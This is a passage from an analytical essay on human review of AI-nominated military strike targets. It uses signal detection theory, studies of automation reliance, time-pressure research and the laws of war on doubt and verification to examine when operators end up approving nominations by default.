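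The yes/yes rule is the reverse of no/no: the joint decision is yes only if both sides decide yes. Bartlett and McCarley treat the two rules as equivalent because they make symmetrical predictions. A nomination system imposes the yes/yes rule, since a strike needs both the machine's nomination and the operator's approval. However, the system cannot make the operator's "yes" independent, and if the operator always follows the machine, the rule reduces to the machine's decision alone.

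People's overall sensitivity came closest to probability matching, but their thresholds did not fit that strategy. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. People may have shifted their thresholds after hearing the machine's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. Or each person may have deferred to the machine in some fixed proportion of disagreements, regardless of how sure they were. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the first explanation, because the second requires deference rates spread almost evenly from 0 to 100% across people.

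Which explanation is right matters a great deal for target approval. An operator who only shifts a threshold will still reject a nomination when the evidence against it is strong enough, but one who defers in half of all disagreements would approve even clearly marked ambulances half the time. For operator A, deferring this way would have the same effect on H and F as approving half of the nominations without examining them.

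A more realistic task gave worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with help from a machine that was also right 93% of the time. Their performance most closely matched a strategy of deferring to the machine half the time. Changing how common knives were or when the machine gave its answer made little difference. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, found that performance fell furthest below the ideal when the machine was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

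All of these studies suggest that people use good machines too little, which fits poorly with the expectation that operators will drift towards approving by default. Under little pressure, people tend to stick to their own judgment even when the machine's is better. But the dot experiments let people look for as long as they liked and told them after each trial whether they were right. The machine's answer was also "no" about half the time, so people regularly practised treating its answer as information, whereas an operator who receives only nominations sees the same answer every time.

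### The best that a pair can achieve

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest sensitivity that a person and a yes-or-no machine can reach together and found a simple approximation:

best joint sensitivity ≈ √(d′² + m² − 0.3·d′·m)

Here m is the machine's sensitivity. The last term represents the information lost when the machine reduces its score to a yes or no, and it would disappear if the machine passed on its full evidence.

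Combining a machine and a person helps most when they are about equally good. Two detectors that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, but a machine at 2 and a person at 1 can reach only about 2.06. When the possible gain is this small, a small error in how much the person trusts the machine can make the pair perform worse than its better member alone. This happened in another of Douer and Meyer's experiments, with 60 students. Those with a sensitivity of 1 who used a machine at 2.3 achieved only 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the machine every time.

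Operator A and the machine from the target example could reach about 3.37 by this formula. With independent evidence, they achieve 3.23 at the strict setting and 3.11 at the looser one. Some shortfall is expected because the formula assumes that the operator can also overrule the machine's rejections and that the machine's threshold is the best one for the pair. It also assumes independent errors, so it overestimates what the pair can achieve when the operator looks at the same image as the machine.

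### How much of the outcome is the operator's

Joint sensitivity can be high even when the operator contributes nothing. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* offers a measure of the operator's own contribution, and applies it to a weapon system that needs a person's authorisation to attack. The measure uses entropy, a standard quantity in information theory for how uncertain an outcome is:

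human share = entropy of the outcome given the machine's classification / entropy of the outcome

The outcome is whether the system attacks an object. The human share is 0 if the machine's classification is enough to predict every attack, and 1 if it doesn't help predict attacks at all. The calculation has to include the objects that the machine rejected, because the classification is the same for every nominated object. If only nominations were counted, any operator who approved some and rejected others would get a share of 1.

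For operator A and the strict machine, with independent evidence, the entropy of the outcome is 0.315 bits per object. Knowing the machine's classification reduces it to 0.089 bits, so A's share of the entropy is 28%. An operator who approves everything has a share of 0.

In the weapon example, the model assumes that the operator is rational and values each outcome as the machine's designers do. The human share then drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator. Real people may contribute more, though not always usefully. The model predicted a share of 12% for the students who did worse than their machine, but their measured share was 46% because they kept overruling it.

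A high share is therefore not a sign of good oversight. If A switches from the strict machine to the looser one and keeps the same threshold, A's share rises from 28% to 44%, but wrong approvals rise from 14 to 43. Someone who decided on each of the strict machine's nominations by tossing a coin would have a share of 34%, higher than A's 28%. The measure is useful for detecting when an operator makes no difference, but it cannot show that an operator's effect is beneficial.

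Entropy describes long-run behaviour, so this measure cannot be applied to a single strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, proposed two measures for single decisions. The first compares the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign using all the available information with those it would assign using only the machine's information, and using only the person's own. It is 0 when the person's own information added nothing. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was given everything the person knew, and is 1 for the best available choice. An operator who had only the machine's image and label could score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, because approving the strike was reasonable given that information but the operator added none of their own.

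## Where the approval threshold should lie

The threshold (1 − v)/v, where v is the validity rate, treats a wrong approval and a missed target as equally bad. Hardly anyone would accept that, since a wrong approval can kill people whom the rules protect, while a missed target may turn up again the next day. Signal detection theory can weight the two errors differently, but someone has to supply the weights.

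### The rule for unequal costs

Suppose the operator has looked at the screen and now believes with probability q that the nomination is valid. Approving it brings the value of a hit with probability q and the cost of a wrong approval with probability 1 − q. Rejecting it brings the value of a correct rejection with probability 1 − q and the cost of a missed target with probability q. Approving is therefore better on average when

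q × (value of a hit + cost of a missed target) > (1 − q) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a wrong approval)

The stake in a nomination is the difference between deciding it correctly and deciding it wrongly, so it equals the benefit of a correct decision plus the harm of a wrong one. Dividing the stake in an invalid nomination by the stake in a valid one gives w, the weight of a wrong approval. The operator should approve when the odds that the nomination is valid, q/(1 − q), exceed w.

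By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds before looking, v/(1 − v), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. So the operator should approve when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [P(invalid) / P(valid)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a wrong approval) / (value of a hit + cost of a missed target)]

or, more briefly, β* = w·(1 − v)/v. Tanner and Swets gave a version of this rule in 1954, and Meyer and Kuchar use it for alarms. On a logarithmic scale the two parts simply add, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out, so a high validity rate can cancel out a high cost of error.

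If 90% of nominations are valid and a wrong approval weighs 20 times as much as a missed target, β* is 20/9, or about 2.2. The operator should then approve only when at least 95% sure (20/21) that the target is valid. Each nomination has a 90% chance of being valid before review, so the evidence on the screen has to raise that probability to at least 95%.

The table shows what the best possible operator would do at three levels of sensitivity, with that weight and with a weight of 5. For a weight of 5, β* is about 0.56. The last column gives the average loss over 100 nominations, counting each missed target as 1, each wrong approval as w and each correct decision as 0.

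| Weight of a wrong approval | d′ | Best c | Valid approved | Invalid approved | Loss per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | +0.40 | 73% | 8% | 41 |
| 20 | 1 | +0.80 | 38% | 10% | 75 |
| 20 | 0.5 | +1.60 | 9% | 3% | 88 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.29 | 90% | 24% | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.59 | 86% | 53% | 39 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.18 | 92% | 82% | 48 |

### Poor evidence pushes the best operator to an extreme

At a d′ of 0.5, an operator using the best threshold rejects nearly everything under the weight that requires 95% certainty and approves nearly everything under the weight of 5, which requires 83% (5/6). The operator learns so little from the screen that their certainty stays close to the 90% they started with, which lies between the two requirements.

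As sensitivity falls, the operator should reject more and more often if w is above the odds of validity, which here are nine to one, and approve more and more often if w is below them. If w is exactly nine, β* is 1 and the best threshold stays neutral however poor the evidence gets.

At a d′ of 0.5, the operator also becomes almost redundant. With a weight of 20, rejecting every nomination unread would give a loss of 90 per 100 nominations, and the operator reduces that only to 88. With a weight of 5, approving everything would give a loss of 50, which the operator reduces to 48.

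An operator who approves by default may not be at fault. Someone who approves 92% of valid nominations and 82% of invalid ones may be doing as well as anyone could with that evidence and the weight given to each kind of error. If the result is unacceptable, the evidence is too poor or wrongful approvals are given too little weight, and telling the operator to concentrate would not fix either problem.

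The choice of weight matters much more when d′ is low. Raising it from 5 to 20 lowers the share of valid nominations approved from 90% to 73% at a d′ of 2, and from 92% to 9% at a d′ of 0.5. A small error about the validity rate can also have a large effect. If the weight is 5 and the validity rate is really 80%, the odds that a nomination is valid are four to one, and the best operator with a d′ of 0.5 approves 42% of valid nominations.

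The best β does not depend on sensitivity, but the best c does, because c = ln β / d′. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) calls the curve that this equation traces the line of optimal response. Lynn and Barrett compare it to walking barefoot through a cluttered room, where people slow down in dim light even though the obstacles are no more numerous or painful.

They warn that analysts who overlook this relationship will find two faults where there is one. In the earlier example, operator C has lower sensitivity than operator A and also looks more lenient. Running the rule backwards gives the weight of a wrong approval, relative to a missed target, that would make each operator's threshold the best one. At 90% validity, that weight is 2.7 for A and 2.4 for C, so C's extra leniency is almost exactly what lower sensitivity calls for. Operator B's weight is 0.6, which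 means B acts as though striking an invalid target mattered less than missing a valid one.

People seem to make some of this adjustment. Lynn and Barrett reanalysed an experiment in which people earned points for judging whether faces were angry. Those with lower sensitivity set more extreme thresholds, both among 67 people for whom misses were penalised more heavily and among 75 for whom angry faces were rare. The relationship was loose (correlation magnitudes of 0.26 and 0.48), but people whose thresholds lay closer to the line earned more points. When misses were penalised more heavily, the most lenient people earned the most points and had the lowest accuracy.

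### A military version of the rule

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied the same reasoning to air defence to seek a rule for when to declare an unknown aircraft hostile. The worked example has four imperfect sources: an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and a shared data network. Their readings can combine in 54 ways, and each combination has its own likelihood ratio.

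With 90% of the aircraft friendly and a high penalty for shooting down a friendly one, the likelihood ratio had to exceed 81 to justify declaring an aircraft hostile. The prior odds and the assumed penalties each contributed a factor of nine. Under that rule, the system would declare only 13% of hostile aircraft hostile, along with 0.06% of friendly ones.

Ralston then raised the friendly share to 99%, which might happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The required ratio becomes 891, but the most incriminating combination of readings reaches only 270, so the optimal policy is never to engage on the basis of these sensors. In the bell-curve model, by contrast, some rare nomination always looks strong enough to approve, however high β* is. The evidence on a targeting screen may be more like Ralston's sensors, with a handful of cues whose combined strength has an upper limit.

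The best remedy in the example was more evidence. Adding three sources, none of them outstanding but all independent of the others, cut the share of friendly aircraft wrongly declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, with the share of hostile aircraft declared hostile held at 50%.

### Who sets the weight

Ralston expected the costs to depend largely on commanders' subjective judgments about matters such as what a hostile aircraft might be carrying and the political consequences of killing one's own side. He thought some of this could be quantified, but that subjective judgment probably couldn't be avoided completely.

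Institutions can change the weight w without stating a number. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported that the US defence secretary cut the military's programme for reducing civilian harm against the advice of senior officers, that US forces had since killed hundreds of noncombatants, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. We can't tell from this what threshold any operator used, and the deaths could have other causes. But such a programme is one way an armed force imposes consequences on itself for wrong approvals, so cutting it plausibly lowers w for everyone down the chain of command.

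Operators also have their own payoffs, which Meyer and Kuchar assume are the same as the system's. That assumption looks weak for staff whose superiors judge them by the number of targets they produce, as one Israeli source described. Every rejection counts against such an operator, who may never hear about a wrong approval. Their threshold could be rational given those incentives but far too low by the commander's standards, let alone those of the people being bombed.

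A single weight for all nominations is also too crude. Wrongly approving a strike on a parked truck is not as serious as wrongly approving one on an apartment block, so β* should vary from one nomination to the next. Misses also vary in seriousness. If half of the valid targets that an operator rejects come back later with better evidence, rejecting a valid target is about half as serious, and a weight of 5 becomes 10. At 90% validity, that change moves the default from approving to rejecting.

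### Whether lives belong on the scale

A deeper objection is that no number of missed targets is as bad as killing one civilian. Taken literally, this makes w infinite, and the operator must reject every nomination because the evidence is never perfect. A pacifist can accept that conclusion, but anyone who thinks some strikes are permissible has accepted some risk of error, which the formula makes explicit.

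That reply is correct, but it doesn't show that w should guide decisions. People can accept a risk, as drivers do, without agreeing to exchange lives at a fixed rate. A fixed rate also has implications that many would reject. With a weight of 5, the operator should approve a nomination that is 84% likely to be valid, so among nominations right at the threshold, one in six strikes would hit something that nobody was entitled to attack. Defenders of the rule would have to say that the five valid strikes justify the wrong one. The rule also adds up harms and benefits without regard to who is affected, although the people killed by wrong approvals are usually not the people the strikes protect.

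The rule is easiest to defend as a check on consistency. If a commander says a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a miss, but an operator's record implies a weight of 2.7, the operator's practice does not match the commander's stated values.

### Doubt and verification in the laws of war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets the main written rules on whom armed forces may attack in wars between states. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

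The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules also bind them as customary law. States have disputed how far the presumption about persons is part of customary law. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

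None of these rules specifies how much doubt is too much. States do not read the presumption as covering every doubt, a reading that would make all attacks on imperfect evidence unlawful. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption covers only "substantial doubt" that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant.

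A legal adviser who did name a required level of certainty would also set a minimum for the weight w. Requiring 95% certainty amounts to a w of 19, and 99% to a w of 99. When 90% of nominations are valid and d′ is 2, an operator who needs to be 99% sure can approve 42% of the valid ones. If d′ is 1, the operator can approve only 3% of them.

The presumption conflicts most sharply with the expected-value rule when the operator has learned nothing from the screen. Under the rule, with a weight of 5, that operator should approve, because nine in ten nominations are valid. Under the presumption they should probably reject, though this depends on whether a machine's track record counts as information about a particular person. The stronger argument seems to be that it does not, because Article 50 concerns doubt about "a person", and a 90% record applies equally to all hundred nominations, so it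 cannot help the operator identify the ten invalid ones. The argument that it does count is that soldiers have always relied on sources because those sources were usually right.

The duty to verify has more to do with sensitivity than with the threshold. The expected-value rule treats d′ as fixed and allows two choices, approve or reject. Article 57 adds a third choice, to look again or find another source. An operator with a d′ of 0.5 could set the best possible threshold and still breach the duty if a better look was feasible.

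In the first table, raising d′ from 0.5 to 2 saves about 27 missed-target equivalents per 100 nominations with a weight of 5, and about 48 with a weight of 20. The extra checking is therefore worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than roughly a quarter of a missed target per nomination at the lower weight, or half at the higher. Whether verification is feasible depends partly on how much time the operator has, and the people who plan attacks also decide how many nominations each operator receives. It would be odd if they could make verification infeasible by sending more nominations.

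### Capping wrong approvals

Commanders who don't want to assign a numerical value to lives can set a limit on F and approve as many valid nominations as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. It requires neither a weight nor a validity rate, and everyone the machine wrongly nominates faces the same maximum risk of being approved as a target.

Holding F at 1% means rejecting many valid nominations. The table below uses this limit and gives the weight that would lead to the same threshold when 90% of nominations are valid.

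| d′ | Valid approved | Implied weight of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 128 |
| 1 | 9% | 56 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 25 |

Operator A, who now approves 95% of valid nominations, could approve only 44% of them under this cap. Ralston found the same trade-off in aircraft identification. Even with mediocre sensors, the system could limit each kind of misidentification to 1%, but it then gave no identification in a large share of cases.

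As the last column shows, a cap still implies a trade-off between wrong approvals and forgone valid targets, but the trade-off varies between operators. Oddly, the best operator has to forgo the most valid targets for each wrong approval avoided.

A cap on F doesn't limit the number of wrong approvals either. If 10% of nominations are invalid, an F of 1% means one wrong approval every ten days at 100 nominations a day, and one every day at 1,000. To keep the number constant if nominations increase tenfold, F must fall to 0.1%. At a d′ of 2, the operator could then approve only 14% of valid nominations, so ten times as many nominations would yield less than four times as many hits.

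Shereshevsky describes a different kind of limit, developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. One version would presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, and another would permit such strikes only against high-value targets. The first would complement a cap on F, because it addresses harm to bystanders and F concerns mistaken targets. The second would remove the nominations for which a miss matters least and w is therefore highest. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets are hard to define, and that fixed limits could encourage the defending side to place its forces among civilians.

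### People move their thresholds too little

An ideal threshold is useful only if people can adopt it, and the "sluggish beta" research suggests that they usually move their threshold only part of the way toward it. They also seem to respond more to how common a signal is than to how serious the consequences of an error are.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested both influences in the same people in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*. Their 319 participants saw two squares for 300 milliseconds and judged which contained more dots. Sometimes a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. At other times a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. In both cases, the best likelihood-ratio threshold is three to one in favour of the cued side.

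The median threshold moved 0.58 from neutral when the cue about likelihood came before the squares, and the best median position was 0.76. With the cue about points, the median threshold moved only 0.19, and the best median position was 0.69. Showing the cues after the squares gave somewhat larger shifts but the same pattern.

The shortfall for likelihood, unlike the one for points, is less certain than it looks. The favoured side was actually correct on 66% of trials, or two to one. By that standard, the best position was about 0.48, and people slightly overshot it. But they received no feedback after each trial, so they had little reason to doubt the stated odds.

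This difference matters for target approval because a high validity rate favours approving, while severe harm from wrong approvals favours rejecting. Lynn and Barrett note that in such situations, people who neglect payoffs can be biased in the wrong direction.

As a rough calculation, suppose an operator makes 76% of the ideal adjustment for the validity rate and 28% of the ideal adjustment for costs, as the median participants did with the early cues. At 90% validity, a weight of 20 and a d′ of 2, β would be 0.43 instead of 2.2. The operator would approve 92% of valid nominations and 28% of invalid ones, when the best rates are 73% and 8%. At a d′ of 0.5, the operator would approve 97% of valid nominations and 93% of invalid ones, when the best rates are 9% and 3%. The operator would then be approving by default, even without fatigue, haste or any special deference to machines.

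The calculation goes far beyond the data. People may well take a wrongful killing far more seriously than the loss of two points. The fractions might also change with sensitivity. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a 2011 experiment, four people shifted their thresholds in favour of the answer with the larger reward, and a fifth ignored the rewards. The four fell furthest short of the ideal shift at short delays, when they had the least evidence and should have shifted the most.

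Researchers disagree about the cause. People may be trying to be right as often as possible, which would explain why they respond to frequencies and neglect payoffs. If 90% of nominations were valid, an operator with that aim and a d′ of 2 would approve 98% of the valid ones and 54% of the invalid ones, regardless of how much harm each kind of error would do.

Another possibility is that people choose well but misjudge the inputs, for instance by exaggerating small probabilities. To test this, Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, measured how each person distorted probabilities and sums of money when choosing between lotteries. The same people then did a visual detection task with unequal odds and rewards. Even after allowing for these distortions, their thresholds were not close to optimal. The thresholds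 were better predicted by how steeply each person's subjective gain rose as the threshold moved away from neutral, as if people moved it further when the first small shift offered a larger gain.

If operators work this way, they will adjust the threshold too little as the evidence gets worse. In the example with a weight of 20, lowering d′ from 2 to 0.5 moves the best threshold four times as far from neutral, but makes the expected gain only 1.6 times as steep at the neutral point.

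*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019) suggests that the shortfall comes from the decision rule instead. People chose between two categories in one task and directly set the boundary between them in another. Distorted probabilities, misjudged frequencies or mistaken beliefs about the evidence should have affected both tasks equally. But people fell further short when choosing case by case, so they may have used a poor rule such as probability matching, which means picking each answer about as often as it tends to be correct. An operator who approves nominations one at a time is doing the kind of task in which people did worse.

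## What time pressure does to sensitivity and bias

An operator's sensitivity (d′) depends on how long they can examine each nomination, although the rules for choosing a threshold treat it as fixed. As more nominations arrive, the operator has less time for each one and gathers less evidence about it. Time pressure can also shift the threshold, because a hurried operator may accept weaker evidence or lean toward approval before looking.

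### How evidence builds toward a decision

Signal detection theory treats the evidence as a single number that the operator already has when deciding. Evidence accumulation models describe how that number builds up. The operator takes in evidence bit by bit, and each bit moves a running total toward an "approve" or a "reject" boundary. The total fluctuates because the evidence is noisy, but on average it drifts toward approval for a valid nomination and toward rejection for an invalid one. The operator gives the answer whose boundary the total reaches first.

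Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, review how researchers have applied these models to air traffic control, driving, medical images and maritime surveillance. The rate of accumulation reflects the quality of the evidence and the person's attention to it. The distance to the boundaries reflects caution, and a starting point closer to one boundary than the other reflects bias. Researchers can estimate these quantities separately by fitting a model to both the choices and the time each one took.

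A convenient unit for the running total is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for "valid" against "invalid". Suppose the boundaries lie at +B and −B and the total starts at s, where a positive s is a head start toward approval. In the simplest version of the diffusion decision model, one of the two main models that Boag and colleagues describe, the approval rates are

H = (1 − e^−(B+s)) / (1 − e^−2B)

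F = (e^(B+s) − 1) / (e^2B − 1)

The table shows the results for two boundary settings, with and without a head start.

| Boundaries | Head start | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 2.36 | 0 |
| ±1 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 1.23 | 0 |
| ±2 | 0.5 | 94% | 21% | 2.33 | −0.35 |
| ±1 | 0.5 | 90% | 54% | 1.16 | −0.69 |

With no head start, moving the boundaries from 2 to 1 cuts the average decision time by about 70%, so a one-minute decision would take about 18 seconds. It also roughly halves sensitivity. With a head start of 0.5, it doubles the bias as well, because the same head start covers a quarter of the distance to an approve boundary at 2 but half the distance to one at 1. An operator whose mild lean toward approval does limited harm when there is plenty of time could therefore approve more than half of the invalid nominations when rushed.

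A head start of 0.5 is reasonable. If 90% of nominations are valid and a wrong approval weighs five times as much as a missed target, these values justify a start of about ln(9/5), or 0.6. An operator who considered only the odds would start at ln 9, or 2.2, which is past a boundary at 2, and would therefore approve without looking.

Evidence accumulation models may fit target review less well than they fit quicker tasks. They usually assume that evidence accumulates in one continuous process, and the studies that Boag and colleagues reviewed involved decisions averaging up to about ten seconds. A one-minute review may have several stages, such as reading the machine's account, zooming in on the image and checking a map. The effects probably run in the same direction in target review, but the exact percentages may differ.

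### How sensitivity grows with time

A simpler approach ignores the boundaries and asks how much sensitivity a given amount of time buys. Psychologists often describe the relationship with a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

d′(t) = A(1 − exp(−(t − t0)/τ))

A is the sensitivity that unlimited time would give. No useful evidence arrives before t0, so d′ is zero until then. After that, the gap between d′ and A shrinks by 63% every τ seconds.

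The table uses illustrative values of 2.5 for A, 3 seconds for t0 and 20 seconds for τ, with a neutral threshold throughout.

| Time per nomination | d′ | Valid approved | Invalid approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2.36 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 1.85 | 82% | 18% |
| 20 seconds | 1.43 | 76% | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 0.74 | 64% | 36% |

Cutting a review from two minutes to one would reduce this operator's sensitivity by almost nothing, because d′ at two minutes is only 2.49, but cutting it from 20 seconds to 10 would reduce sensitivity by about half. A commander who had seen the request rate double once without harm could easily misjudge the effect of a second doubling.

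d′ depends heavily on τ, which will differ between tasks. If τ were 5 seconds, as it might be for checking one visible feature, 10 seconds would already give a d′ of 1.88. If τ were two minutes, perhaps because the operator has to open and read a second source, a full minute would give only 0.95. The quick check may also have a much lower maximum d′, since looking at a truck for longer won't reveal who owns it.

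The best threshold is rarely neutral, and it moves further from neutral as sensitivity falls. At 90% validity with a weight of 5, an operator using the best threshold would approve 18% of invalid nominations at 60 seconds and 67% at 10 seconds. With a weight of 20, the operator would approve 7% of invalid nominations at 10 seconds but reject about three-quarters of valid ones.

### Hurrying and skipping

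Suppose one operator reviews 60 nominations an hour, spending a minute on each, and the rate then doubles to 120. The operator can spend 30 seconds on every nomination, or spend a full minute on half of them and approve the rest unseen. The comparison uses the same curve and a neutral threshold for every nomination the operator examines, and it ignores the queue that would form.

| | Hurrying | Skipping |
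|---|---|---|
| Valid approved | 82% | 94% |
| Invalid approved | 18% | 56% |
| Calculated d′ | 1.85 | 1.41 |
| Calculated c | 0 | −0.85 |
| Accuracy at 90% validity | 82% | 89% |

Skipping triples the wrong approvals but gives higher accuracy because most nominations are valid. In an hour with 108 valid nominations and 12 invalid ones, a reviewer who skips rejects about 13 fewer valid targets than one who hurries, but wrongly approves about 4.6 more invalid ones. Hurrying is therefore better if one wrong approval is worse than about 2.8 missed targets.

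The comparison is slightly unfair to skipping, because skipping also makes the operator more lenient overall. But an operator who hurried every review and relaxed the threshold enough to approve 94% of valid nominations would still wrongly approve only 38% of invalid ones, compared with 56% for an operator who skipped some reviews. A thirty-second review gives more than three-quarters of the sensitivity of a one-minute review, so spreading the time evenly makes better use of it.

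This advantage disappears when time gets very short. At 240 requests an hour, or 15 seconds each, hurrying and skipping lead to about the same rate of wrong approvals if their hit rates are equal. At 360 an hour, someone who gives one nomination in six a full minute and approves the rest would wrongly approve 85% of the invalid ones. Someone who gives each nomination 10 seconds would wrongly approve 91% at the same hit rate, partly because getting oriented takes three of those seconds. An operator at that rate who stops reading most nominations may be doing as well as the workload allows.

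Skipping also makes the record misleading. As with operator A earlier, approving nominations unseen lowers the calculated d′, here from 2.36 to 1.41, and moves c from 0 to −0.85, even though the skipper judges the examined nominations as well as before. An operator who spent 20 seconds on every nomination and set a lenient threshold would produce nearly the same figures. Only the individual review times would distinguish the two, because the skipper's would cluster near a minute and near zero.

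People can also skip some of the information in a single nomination. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, reports that the ways of coping with time pressure cited most often in earlier research are working faster, paying more attention to the information that seems most important, and ignoring some of the information. An operator might look at the image but not the location's history, which would shorten the review and lower A for it.

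### What people change when time runs short

Every study in the review by Boag and colleagues that increased time pressure found that people lower their boundaries, whether the researchers tightened a deadline, gave people more items to process in the same time or told them to put speed first. Adding items is the closest match to a rising request rate.

Several of those studies come from a series of ship-classification experiments by Hector Palada and colleagues. Participants watched five shipping lanes from a drone's viewpoint, with cloud partly hiding the ships, and classified each ship by the equipment on its deck, such as cranes, masts and lifeboats. With tighter deadlines, they took in evidence faster overall, but the gap between the rates for correct and incorrect answers narrowed, so accuracy fell. When participants also had to respond to a simple secondary signal, they accumulated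 evidence about it more slowly, which suggests that the extra effort for the ships drew on their spare attention.

Telling an operator to be more careful would therefore recover only part of the loss. If the deadline allowed it, the operator could raise the boundaries again, but evidence taken in at speed would still be worse. An operator who also has to monitor a radio may have little attention to spare.

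The effect on bias is less consistent. In simulated air traffic control, people under time pressure became more ready to report that two aircraft were on course to come too close. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found that time pressure made their 45 participants less ready to report a threat. Each participant had either 5 or 10 seconds per X-ray image to find a gun or knife, and had to uncover the image through a small movable window so the researchers could track how much they inspected. For half of the images, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time gave its answer first.

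Sensitivity fell from 2.81 with the 10-second limit to 1.96 with the shorter one. The criterion, with "threat" as the positive response, moved from −0.244 to −0.048. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. People with less time moved the window faster and inspected less of the bags that contained no threat before giving up. They also found threats more reliably in the part of the image where threats usually appeared than elsewhere, a difference that was absent with the 10-second limit.

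Some of the shift in bias may be an artefact, because the researchers told participants that failing to answer in time would count as "no threat". But the structure of the search probably matters too. A screener looks for a weapon and clears the bag if none turns up, so a search that ends early usually ends in clearance. An operator who starts by accepting the machine's nomination and looks for reasons to reject it, such as a child or a medical marking, will approve the target if the search ends early, whereas one who must find positive proof that the target is valid will reject it. Time pressure could therefore raise or lower F, depending on the instructions.

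The advantage for usual locations is also worrying. If most invalid nominations are invalid for one familiar reason, a hurried operator will probably check only for that and miss those that are invalid for other reasons.

### Whether haste makes people follow the machine

Time pressure could also make people rely more on the machine, but the evidence is mixed. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved joint performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that complying with the aid had a greater benefit for hard-to-find targets. This fits the earlier finding that people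 use good machines too little, since some people overrule the machine less when they have no time to second-guess it.

In the luggage study by Rieger and colleagues, however, people given 5 seconds relied on the aid no more than people given 10. They suggest that the earlier experiments used much stricter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid, and that their own aid was too unreliable to be worth following. Participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3% against 86.3%).

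The timing of the advice may also matter. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment the advice came before the person's own inspection, and the shorter limit worsened performance with or without the aid. In the other it came after the inspection, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for people working alone. A nomination system normally uses the less favourable order, since the operator learns the machine's nomination before seeing anything else.

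In two later experiments, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure lowered sensitivity for people working alone, but not for people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less when they had the aid and when time was short, and those using the aid were always less sensitive than the aid alone. The aid seems to have kept joint sensitivity up while people checked less of its work.

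An operator reviewing nominations can't get the same protection. The aids in these experiments gave "yes" outputs on some trials and "no" on others, so a person who copied them still separated the two kinds of case. Every nomination is a "yes", so relying more on the nominations can't help the operator distinguish one from another and can only raise F along with H.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured reliance more directly in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They did so on 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds and on 14.8% after 10 seconds. Their initial answers were worse at 2 seconds and so disagreed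 with the system more often, which could explain the difference without any increase in trust.

When the system was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy relative to people's initial answers by 44% at a viewing time of 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Any study of a highly accurate machine will have the same problem, because it depends on errors that the machine rarely makes.

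Experts behave somewhat similarly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cutoff used in genetic testing. Bad advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of assisted estimates both with and without the countdown (19 of 280 in each condition).

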